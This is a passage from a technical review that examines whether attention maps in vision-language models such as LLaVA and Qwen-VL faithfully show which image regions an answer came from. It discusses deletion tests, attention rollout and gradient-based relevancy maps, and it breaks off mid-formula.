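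Zhao and colleagues attribute the position bias to language models' general preference for recent tokens. An earlier paper had proposed leaving the positional encoding out of the scores as a remedy, but this lowered FastV's average to 58.4. FastV reads its weights at an early layer, so the strength of the bias there doesn't transfer directly to a final-layer map. To check another layer for the bias, one can average its maps over many unrelated images and look for a gradient from top to bottom.

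### Does an image token still describe its own patch?

Even if an attention weight measures how much information the model takes from an image token, it doesn't show what that information is, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches and the decoder can mix it further. The decoder's causal mask prevents the top-left token from attending to any other image token, but allows the bottom-right token in LLaVA-1.5 to attend to all 575 others.

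This suggests another possible reason for the position bias, which is that later tokens draw more attention because they have gathered more information from the image. Correcting the bias improves accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation in the early layers, where tokens have gathered little information, but it could still be true in later layers.

The clearest experiment on mixing comes from text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models that turn each word into a vector and compute an answer from an attention-weighted average of the vectors. One version used a BiLSTM encoder, which passes information along the sentence in both directions, while the other encoded each word separately. Jain and Wallace then compared the attention weights with a gradient-based measure of importance, the sensitivity of the output to each word when the attention weights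 stay fixed.

The table gives the average agreement between the two rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For datasets with two classes, the values are for the negative class.

| Dataset | Encoder that mixes words | Encoder that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 |
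| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions that need two facts) | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Agreement was higher without mixing on every dataset Jain and Wallace tested. Without mixing, a word can reach the output only through its own weight. With mixing, the vector for "was" can carry information about "waste", a word someone used to describe the film, and the heat map will show the influence of "waste" as weight on "was". They offer mixing only as a hypothesis for the difference in agreement, since the two encoders also differ in other ways. A VLM has many more layers in which mixing can happen.

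The evidence from VLMs is less direct. Wei and colleagues found that the vectors of image tokens resemble one another much more than those of text tokens. Mixing would produce that pattern, but so would the fact that the image tokens all come from an image. They also applied the model's output step to each image token's vector after each layer to find the closest words. The share of words from human captions found this way rose from 0.10 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32. The vectors clearly change a great deal with depth, but this result can't show which patch's content ended up where.

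The mixing can't be complete, however, because localisation heads couldn't locate named objects as reliably as they do if every token held the same blend of the whole picture. But a token's attention weight depends on its key, while the information a head takes from it comes from its value. A token on the dog could have a key that still matches "dog" and a value that also holds information about the lawn, the lead and the person holding it.

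### Did the model need what it took?

A photograph usually contains more than one piece of evidence for the same answer. For example, a dog's face and its lead may each be enough for the answer "A dog". If the model takes information from both, each can get a high weight although neither is necessary. In other cases, the model could give the same answer without any of the visual evidence. When asked what colour a ripe banana is, it may attend to the banana even though it would have answered "Yellow" with the banana hidden.

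Pruning experiments give an idea of how redundant image tokens are. This table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores in tests by Zhao and colleagues when it kept all 576 image tokens, the 128 with the highest weights according to FastV, or the top 128 after their corrections to the weights.

| Benchmark | All 576 | 128 by raw weight | 128 by corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 85.9 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
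| TextVQA | 58.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 63.1 | 59.6 | 62.5 |

Removing more than three quarters of the image tokens with the corrected selection lowers scores by only 0.6 points on average. On TextVQA, 64 tokens were enough for a score of 57.1. How many tokens the model can do without depends on the question. POPE asks about single objects, some of which may cover only a few patches, and its scores fall the most when the selection is poor. On ScienceQA, the model does better with fewer image tokens, so many of them evidently weren't helping.

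These results are only indirect evidence about patches with high weights, because pruning removes the patches with low weights. Showing that a high-weight patch was unnecessary would require removing it. The corrected selection does suggest that not all of the patches with the highest raw weights are essential, since it replaced some of them and the scores improved. An average score can also hide changes in individual answers, because a question the model newly gets right cancels out one it newly gets wrong.

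FastV deletes tokens after the encoder and the first decoder layers have run, so the surviving tokens may already contain information from the deleted ones. An image token may therefore be redundant even when its region of the photograph isn't. The deletion tests in the next section avoid this problem by hiding a region before the image enters the model.

### Would different attention have given a different answer?

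If the model would have given the same answer with its attention elsewhere, it is hard to say that attending to the dog led to that answer. Jain and Wallace applied this argument to text models in 2019. They compared attention with other measures of importance, and they also changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed.

They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when most of the original weight had been on a few words. One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and shuffling the weights for positive cases changed the output a lot.

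Next, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m), with m = (α + β)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. The search often found alternative weights whose JSD from the originals was close to that maximum. For one hostile film review, the original map highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", but both give a clearly negative score of 0.01.

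In these models, the prediction depends on a weighted average of the words' vectors, so with two classes it depends on a weighted average of one score per word. Suppose four words have scores of 2, 2, 0 and −2. The weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 1.4. Swapping the first two weights also gives 1.4, so the prediction stays the same although the map now highlights a different word.

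Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights by removing words. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the words with the highest weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest. But on film and business reviews, the decision changed only after many words were removed, which is evidence against the weights being faithful explanations. Redundancy could also produce this result, since a long, angry review would still be recognizably negative without any one of its words.

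### What the reply rescues

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance. They object to the experiments with alternative weights for two reasons. First, Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another doesn't make the original false.

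Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of model on tasks with two classes.

They first trained models with all weights fixed to be equal. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts. The model doesn't need attention for such tasks, so testing alternative weights on them proves nothing. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered there.

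They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for negative cases in the diabetes task, so the alternative weights found for those cases are less impressive.

For the third test, they trained an entire model to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. Its training minimised

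L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the new model's predictions and weights, ŷ_b and α_b are the original's, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The resulting models were about as accurate as the originals, with average divergences between 0.41 and 0.51 for the best of them. Alternative attention can therefore come from a properly trained model, though usually at a higher cost in changed predictions than the search for single texts had suggested.

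The last test was whether the weights would help a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives that model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

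The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned on its own did. The imitating model's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures some real information about which words matter for a task.

That conclusion seems right, but it is narrower than the claim that a map explains a particular answer. Mixing could also explain the imitating model's poor results. If that model learned to read information about "waste" from the vector at "was", its weights would not help a model that receives only the word "was", but they would still show where the imitating model got its information. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the alternatives should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful explanation in attention weights.

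### What carries over to VLMs

The models in this debate had a single layer of attention and mostly chose between two classes, which makes it easy to change the weights without changing the output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models to imitate the original model's output with different attention weights, but the method failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A VLM also answers questions, and it chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so different weights that give the same output might be rarer there.

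In a single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, different attention weights can always produce the same output. The head computes a weighted sum of 576 image value vectors, each with 128 numbers. A change to the 576 weights leaves the head's output and the image's total share of attention the same if it satisfies 128 + 1 = 129 linear equations. This leaves at least 576 − 129 = 447 independent ways to change the weights. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small enough changes in those directions keep them valid. Because no weight may fall below zero, the size of these changes is limited, and the calculation doesn't show how different the resulting map could look.

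Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. The model computes its weights from queries and keys, and it may have no way to produce the alternative weights. The equations show only that different maps can give the same head output, which doesn't make the model's map wrong.

Changing a VLM's attention can alter its answers. When Kang and colleagues moved weight from the sinks to other image tokens in selected heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 3.3 to 9.3 on MMVP, a test that uses pairs of images the model's encoder confuses. Its F1 score on POPE rose only from 85.9 to 86.5, and fell to 70.3 when they moved the weight to text tokens instead. These experiments changed many heads in many layers at once. In Kim and colleagues' tests on naming the main object, switching off a single head usually made little difference. The weights behind one published map may therefore not determine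 the answer, even if attention as a whole does.

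## Do attention maps pass tests of where the answer came from?

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on the bright part of a map by hiding that part of the image and asking the question again. The published results seem contradictory, partly because the studies made their maps differently. Some used the final layer's attention, some averaged over all layers, and one used a separately trained module.

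### Does the map cover the spot where the model points?

*AnswerMap* (2026) has the most detailed tests of final-layer maps, but it isn't a neutral source, because it compares attention with its own method on tests of its own choosing. Its method makes a map by showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether the strip contains the object. Most of the results are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

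In the first test, the model reads a phrase that describes one object and returns the coordinates of the object's centre. Each method makes a map for the same phrase. The map's score is its AUC, the probability that it gives the cell containing the model's point a higher value than a random cell, so a map with no information scores 0.5. The phrases came from RefCOCOg and RefCOCO+, two sets of object descriptions (800 examples each), and from CAVE, which describes odd things in pictures (334 examples).

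| Method | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+ | CAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip questions, 8 × 8 grid | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Strip questions, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids combined | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.626 |
| Relevancy map (attention combined with gradients) | 0.656 | 0.689 | 0.668 |
| Occlusion (hiding one cell at a time) | 0.649 | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 0.490 | 0.456 |
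| Attention rollout (weights combined across layers) | 0.457 | 0.475 | 0.543 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Random map | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.497 |

The last layer's map did no better than a random one. The paper attributes this to visual sink tokens, since the map's centre hardly moved when the phrase changed. The paper's own maps depend on the image. Their AUC was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.475 with another example's image.

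Oddly, the "best" layer scores below the last one. Layer 15 was chosen as best by comparing all 36 layers on 200 of the RefCOCOg examples. The paper doesn't name the measure used, but its full results for RefCOCOg suggest one.

| Map | AUC | Brightness at the point (chance 0) | Distance from map's centre to the point | Correlation between the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.380 | −0.22 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
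| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | −0.15 | 0.193 | −0.036 |
| Random map | 0.486 | −0.05 | 0.188 | 0.048 |

Brightness is measured in standard deviations from the map's average, and distance as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Layer 15 beats the last layer only on correlation, so it was probably chosen by that measure. A map could do better on correlation alone if it is brighter on the correct side of the image but dark at the exact point. The paper concludes that attention is at or below chance even at its best layer, which doesn't follow if another layer has a higher AUC.

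The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at the selected layer had an AUC of 0.634, which is well above chance and the best result the paper lists for that model, apart from its own method. The strip questions scored 0.823 on that model, 0.813 on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 0.768 on InternVL3.5-8B.

Grid size may explain part of the gap. One cell of an 8 × 8 map covers a large area and gets full credit for a point anywhere inside it, while an attention map with smaller cells has to be bright in exactly the right place. The authors reply that their finest map, which combines two grids, scores highest. But their formula gives that map only seven distinct bands in each direction, so it is coarser than the 8 × 8 map. Grid size can't explain the whole gap, though, because occlusion also used the 8 × 8 grid and scored 0.649.

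A more basic problem is that pointing at an object is a different task from answering a question about it. In the invented example of the dog on a red lead, the model would point at the dog even though its answer depended on the lead, so a faithful map, bright on the lead, would fail this test. The strip questions have an advantage here because they also ask the model where it recognises the object.

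### Does hiding the bright region change the answer?

The second test in *AnswerMap* checks more directly where the answer came from. *AnswerMap* divided each image into 64 cells, painted the map's eight brightest cells grey, asked the model the question again and counted how often a correct answer changed. It used 400 TextVQA questions about text in images and 800 GQA questions about objects and their relations, and repeated the TextVQA test with blur instead of grey.

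| Region hidden | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions | TextVQA | TextVQA, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip questions | 22.4% | 26.2% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Occlusion | 18.2% | 19.2% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Relevancy map | 17.1% | 15.3% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| Token Activation Map | 8.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Attention, last layer | 4.2% | 4.9% | 18.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 3.0% | 2.2% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
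| Attention rollout | 3.4% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Random region | 4.5% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Random region outside all the maps' regions | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The authors' conclusion that attention fails both tests is fair for GQA, where hiding the last layer's region changed 4.2% of answers and hiding a random region changed 4.5%. On TextVQA, however, hiding the last layer's region changed more than twice as many answers as hiding a random one. With 400 questions, the ten-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On this task, final-layer attention gives some information about where the answer came from, though much less than several other methods do.

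Some of that information may have little to do with the question. If attention tends to fall on any writing in an image, hiding the region with the most attention will often remove the words the question is about. As a control, researchers could use the map from a different question about the same image, which would show how much of the effect comes from this tendency.

The attention maps used as baselines in these tests also don't depend on the words the model generated, so they aren't word-level maps of the answer. The paper calls them "answer-free". This may matter little for a one-word answer, but a map for the fifth word of a sentence comes from a later position and could look quite different.

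The paper gives deletion results for attention only on the 4B model. On each of the other three models, deleting the region picked by the strip questions changed between 45.8% and 51.1% of correct TextVQA answers, and deleting the region picked by occlusion gave a result within one percentage point of that. Deleting a random region changed between 7.4% and 9.6%.

*Seeing It or Not?* (2025) tested late-layer maps on a much smaller scale, using eight samples with LLaVA-1.5. It made the maps by averaging attention from the last layers over heads. When the image was revealed bit by bit, starting with each map's brightest areas, these attention maps outperformed gradient-based maps from the image encoder. The paper's own method, which combines attention from all layers, was more stable and often better. Eight samples are too few to show how final-layer maps behave in general.

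### Successful tests of other attention maps

Some other kinds of attention map have done better. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, made a map for each word piece in a model's answers to questions about charts. They report that a deletion test confirmed that the maps were faithful to the model's behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the effect and on how large an effect hiding a random region would have had.

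Their maps combine attention from all heads and layers, so the result doesn't apply to the final layer alone. Charts may also suit deletion tests unusually well. If the question is about the height of one bar, hiding that bar removes the only place where the answer appears, whereas a photograph often shows the same thing in several ways.

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) found a much larger effect in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. They added a module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model works through a question, it writes down what it needs to check, and the grounder gathers information from the image and inserts it into the model's reasoning. The grounder has its own attention weights over the image. They measured the effect of hiding the regions with the highest weights on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual details.

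| Part of the image hidden | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | |
| Random regions | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Regions the grounder attended to | 36.5% | −47.3 |

The random control makes this a convincing test of the grounder's map, which is separate from the decoder's own attention. Zhu and colleagues trained the grounder to collect useful evidence, partly by rewarding it when its attention matched a map from another vision-language model, whereas an ordinary decoder gets no such training.

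The deletion test also can't show that the information reached the answer through the grounder. If a question is about a small sign, hiding the sign makes the question unanswerable, so a good object detector could choose regions that are just as damaging to hide. A successful test supports the claim that the region mattered, but the attention weights may have only located the region, without carrying its content to the answer.

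*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports smaller losses from hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 11.3 points for PaliGemma-3B. It concludes that attention is causally necessary. To know whether the choice of patches mattered, we would need to compare these losses with the loss from hiding a random 30%. In the other two studies, hiding smaller or comparable random regions changed 8.2% of correct TextVQA answers and lowered the V* Bench score by 6.1 points, so part of the loss here may come from hiding that much of the image, regardless of which patches are chosen.

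### What happens when the model can't attend to the image?

Researchers can also leave the photograph intact and block attention to it. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) did this at chosen points in an answer. They paired a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle and told the model to reply in a fixed format, beginning "The fruit in the image is". They blocked attention in all layers and heads, either from only the position predicting the next token or from every position after the image.

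The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right fruit.

| Attention blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, from the predicting position | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, from all positions after the image | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During the introductory words, from all positions after the image | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

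The models evidently need the image when they name the fruit, but not while they write the words leading up to it. Attention to the image, averaged over layers and heads, also peaks at the fruit's name. In this task, the image's total share of attention is a reasonable sign of when the model uses the image. The experiment doesn't show which patches the model uses, because it blocks all of them.

Even the total share can mislead. Gupta and colleagues found that it stays high one step later, when the model reads the fruit's name and predicts what comes next, so a map mistakenly drawn from the word's own position could look right. The first token in the sequence also received a weight of about 0.3 in an example from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, yet blocking it throughout the answer raised that model's fruit accuracy to 71.1%.

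In its wrong answers under blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed a common fruit such as an apple or a banana. The 0.5B version answered with nouns from the maths puzzle, such as "money". Some correct answers under blocking were therefore lucky guesses, and a method that counts only changed answers would miss that the model no longer used the photograph in those cases.

Increasing attention can also improve a model's answers, but more attention to the image isn't always better. Gupta and colleagues gave models a photograph and a caption that disagreed about where an object was, and asked them to describe its position according to each. They multiplied LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the image when it began to describe the position in the photograph, and its attention to the caption when it began to describe the position in the caption. The model's accuracy on the photograph rose from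 24.3% to 52.9%. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer instead lowered that accuracy to 15.1%.

### Can a map show whether the answer is right?

People sometimes treat a sharp, well-placed attention map as a sign that they can trust the answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tests the sharpness part of this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, it averages attention over heads and answer tokens, then measures how spread out the map is and how many separate bright clusters it has.

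Across 3,090 pooled examples, correctness had almost no correlation with the number of clusters (0.001, 95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) or the spread (−0.012, −0.047 to 0.024). A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps, with access to the right labels, reached only 52–55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same result.

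Attention still contains some information about whether an answer is correct, but a person looking for a compact bright spot won't see it. A classifier trained on all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5's attention reached an AUC of 0.725, where AUC here means the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one. A classifier that used the model's internal vector at a single layer reached 0.956.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured where attention falls in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, using VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the part of each image that contains the evidence. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. In one example, a model wrongly connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", apparently because the two often occur together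 in text.

According to the paper, the models see the evidence but don't believe it. But two different failures would produce the same map. The model may have misread the evidence, in which case the map is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The map would be misleading if the model instead answered from patterns learned from text. Hiding the evidence and asking again would help to tell these failures apart, because an answer based on text alone should usually stay the same.

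*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports similar failures in questions about differences between images. Sometimes attention hardly reaches the relevant region, and sometimes it reaches the region but the model describes the wrong attribute. The paper calls the second case post-hoc rationalisation, meaning the model makes up a plausible explanation that overrides what it attended to. The model could also have simply misread the attribute.

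These findings show that a neat map over the right object is poor evidence that an answer is correct. The maps may still be faithful, since even a wrong answer can have a faithful map.

### Do the maps match where people look?

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people who described 200 photographs. They trained four small captioning models and compared the models' attention with where the people looked. Their ceiling was the average agreement between two people, a correlation of only about 0.25 to 0.27.

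The two models with transformer decoders reached 47–74% of that ceiling, even though the comparison used whichever attention head matched people best. Two models with an older kind of decoder, the LSTM, reached 81–89%. But the LSTM models' maps were diffuse and changed little between two description tasks, less than human gaze did. A map can therefore resemble human gaze because it covers the generally interesting parts of a picture, so agreement with gaze measures only the map's plausibility.

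### What can go wrong in a deletion test?

Deletion tests can mislead too, because a photograph with grey squares is unlike most of what a VLM saw in training. The answer may change because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. Deleting a random region of the same size for comparison deals with much of this problem. It is also reassuring that the TextVQA test gave nearly the same results with blurring as with grey.

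Some answers change under almost any damage, so the random control is essential. *AnswerMap* includes a test on POPE's yes/no questions about objects. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object wasn't there.

| The model's "yes" | Changed after hiding the strip map's region | Changed after hiding a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Object was present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
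| Object was absent | 69.5% | 11.2% |

When the model falsely answered "yes", the object was not in the image, and hiding a random region changed these answers eight times as often as correct ones. Without the random-region comparison, the 69.5% for hiding the map's region might suggest that the map had found the source of the false "yes".

Hiding random regions is an imperfect control, because they often fall on sky or grass. Hiding a face disturbs the picture more than hiding grass, whatever the question is. A stricter control would hide an equally detailed region that has nothing to do with the question.

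The paper also shows that hiding a region can do more than remove evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B could answer some TextVQA questions with the entire image blanked. Hiding only the strip map's region changed 22.0% of its answers to those questions, compared with 2.4% for a random region. The model may guess from the question when it sees nothing, but when it sees most of the picture, it may read some other text and answer with that.

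### Redundant evidence

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, raise a different objection. If a model can answer from the question alone, even a perfect map gets the worst possible deletion score, because hiding the right part of the image changes nothing. In their example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and a box that a person drew around the racket serves as the map. The model's confidence hardly falls as the box's contents disappear.

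A test that adds parts back to an empty image doesn't distinguish good maps from bad ones when the model is already confident in its answer before it sees any of the image. Every map then gets a perfect score, including a random one.

Ky and colleagues propose hiding parts of the image and words of the question together. If f is the model's confidence in its answer, the deletion half of their score is

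synergy = f(both hidden) − f(image part hidden) − f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

They calculate this for parts of increasing size and average the results, along with a matching score for adding parts back. An invented example shows what scores well under the formula.

| What the map marks | Nothing hidden | Image part hidden | Words hidden | Both hidden | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
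| Image part and words, both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image part and words, either one enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Image part and words that don't matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula works well when the model needs both the image and the question. When either alone is enough, a map that marks the right evidence scores lower than one that marks irrelevant parts, so the formula doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence. The score measures whether the answer depended on the image and the question together, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness.

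Ky and colleagues also show that explanation methods rank very differently when tested by hiding parts of the image than when tested by hiding words (Kendall's τ of −0.06). They take this as a failure of the tests. It could also mean that some methods are good at finding important image regions and bad at finding important words.

Redundancy within the image causes the same difficulty. *AnswerMap* cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026), by Song, Wang and colleagues, as finding that attention's faithfulness varies from input to input. According to that summary, often no single attended region is necessary. If so, an average deletion score may combine maps that mark redundant evidence with maps that mark no evidence.

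But redundancy can't explain all of attention's failures in the TextVQA test. Hiding the strip map's region, one eighth of the image, changed 53.4% of correct answers, while hiding the last layer's region changed 18.3%. Even if the second group of questions falls entirely within the first, attention missed a region whose removal changed the answer in at least 35% of cases. The same subtraction gives at least 18% for GQA. This argument doesn't depend on strip maps being good explanations in general, because it uses only the fact that hiding their regions changed the answers.

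### Comparing answers when the wording changes

Longer answers are also harder to score, because a model that loses part of the image may write a different sentence. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention at the fruit's name, one model wrote that the fruit was "not oranges, its a close-up of oranges". Their automatic judge counted this as correct because the model had recovered after the block ended. A script that compared only the first word after "is" would have counted it as a change.

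One remedy is to ask the model for a single word or phrase, as the strip method paper does. Another is to keep the original answer and measure how much its probability falls when part of the image is removed. This keeps the words the same, so the test can score each token separately, as Xing and colleagues did with a blurred image.

One drawback of keeping the words fixed is that a deletion test on a later piece of a word, such as the "ardo" in "Leonardo", would show no effect from removing any part of the image, because the preceding text already makes that piece predictable. For a word-level map, it makes sense to measure the probability of the whole word.

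### Why do the results differ?

The choice of layer probably explains some of the disagreement. In *AnswerMap*, the relevancy map had an AUC of 0.656 on RefCOCOg with all layers combined, but only 0.420 with the last block alone. This fits the blocking experiments described earlier, in which models took in most of the image information they needed well before the final layer. The difference between layers also helps reconcile the positive result of Hutchinson and colleagues with the last layer's poor scores.

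Combining layers isn't enough by itself, though. Attention rollout also combines every layer, but it did no better than chance on RefCOCOg and barely better than a random region on TextVQA. Unlike rollout, relevancy maps also use gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each attention weight, and this may reduce the influence of sinks.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. In the benchmark by Ky and colleagues, which covered three models and three sets of questions, rollout was among the best methods and the Token Activation Map was close to random, the reverse of their order in the strip paper. The average synergy scores were 0.101 for rollout, 0.081 for the Token Activation Map and 0.073 for random maps. These gaps were small compared with the variation between examples, although rollout's lead over random was statistically significant.

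The two rankings can both be right because a deletion test on the image scores only the image map, while the synergy score also depends on how well a method ranks the words of the question. Neither result establishes how faithful a raw final-layer map is, and Ky and colleagues didn't include one.

The type of question also matters. Reading a sign or finding a small object depends on a few patches, so hiding them has a large effect, while questions about common objects offer more ways to reach the same answer. Even the strip questions changed less than half as many answers on GQA as on TextVQA, and final-layer attention lost all of its advantage over random regions.

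Most of these studies average over heads, which can obscure a few useful ones. The localisation heads that Kang and colleagues found are a natural alternative. *AnswerMap* includes a version that selects heads separately for each image, and hiding the regions it marked did no better than hiding random ones. But Kang and colleagues had already found that heads selected this way locate objects less accurately than fixed heads chosen on other images. A fair deletion test would use the fixed heads and compare them with the final-layer average on the same questions.

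## Which other methods show the image regions behind an answer?

A final-layer attention map uses the attention weights of one layer from a single run. Some alternatives combine the weights of many layers. Others work without attention weights, either by comparing each image token's vector with a word or by changing the image and checking how the answer changes. A bright patch means something different in each method, so two maps of the same answer can differ without either being wrong.

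### Attention rollout

Much of the image information in an answer can arrive through the question words, and a map drawn at the predicting position misses it. Rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), follows these indirect routes by multiplying the layers' attention weights together. Each layer also keeps the vector a position already has, so rollout first mixes the weights with an identity matrix, usually half and half, as in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026):

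Â⁽ˡ⁾ = ½ Ā⁽ˡ⁾ + ½ I

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽¹⁾

Here Ā⁽ˡ⁾ holds layer l's weights averaged over heads, I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. The row of R for the predicting position gives the map.

Suppose a model has two layers. In layer 1, the question word gives 0.8 of its attention to the dog's patch, and the predicting position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the predicting position gives 0.8 to the question word and 0.2 to itself. The predicting position never attends to the dog, so its attention map is dark in both layers. The mixing halves each 0.8 to 0.4, and rollout multiplies the two steps to give the dog 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

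Rollout needs one run and access to every layer's attention weights, but it assumes a half-and-half split. It treats a layer that rewrites a vector the same as one that barely changes it, and it ignores the value vectors and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, which may differ from how the model's vectors change.

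Sinks can also dominate the result in a deep model. If every position gives 60% of its attention to the start token, each layer moves 30% of the remaining weight there. After 32 layers, only about 0.001% of the weight (0.7³²) is left for all other positions, and the image map is made from that remainder.

Rollout also doesn't depend on which word the model chose, so if "dog" and "sheep" are both possible next words, they get the same map. In experiments for *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by altering attention, rollout on a generative decoder produced large artifacts at the last two image patches. The paper suggests the causal mask as a possible cause, but the mask can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the layers' attention matrices can only move weight towards earlier positions.

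*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input to the output. The computation grows with d²n⁴, compared with dn² for rollout, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 600 tokens, attention flow takes about 11.5 million times as much computation as rollout, ignoring constant factors.

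### Adding gradients to the weights

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) proposed a method that does depend on the chosen word. It uses the gradient of the word's score with respect to each attention weight. This gradient measures how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads. The next table applies the first two steps to one head, using invented numbers.

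| Patch | Weight | Gradient for "dog" | Kept for "dog" | Gradient for "sheep" | Kept for "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the lawn (a sink) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Dog's head | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.100 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Woolly rug | 0.04 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.060 |

The attention sink has the largest weight but contributes little to either word, and the two words get different maps. The method drops negative products, so the map for "dog" doesn't show that the rug lowered the score for that word.

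Relevance then builds up from layer to layer by the rule

R ← R + ĀR

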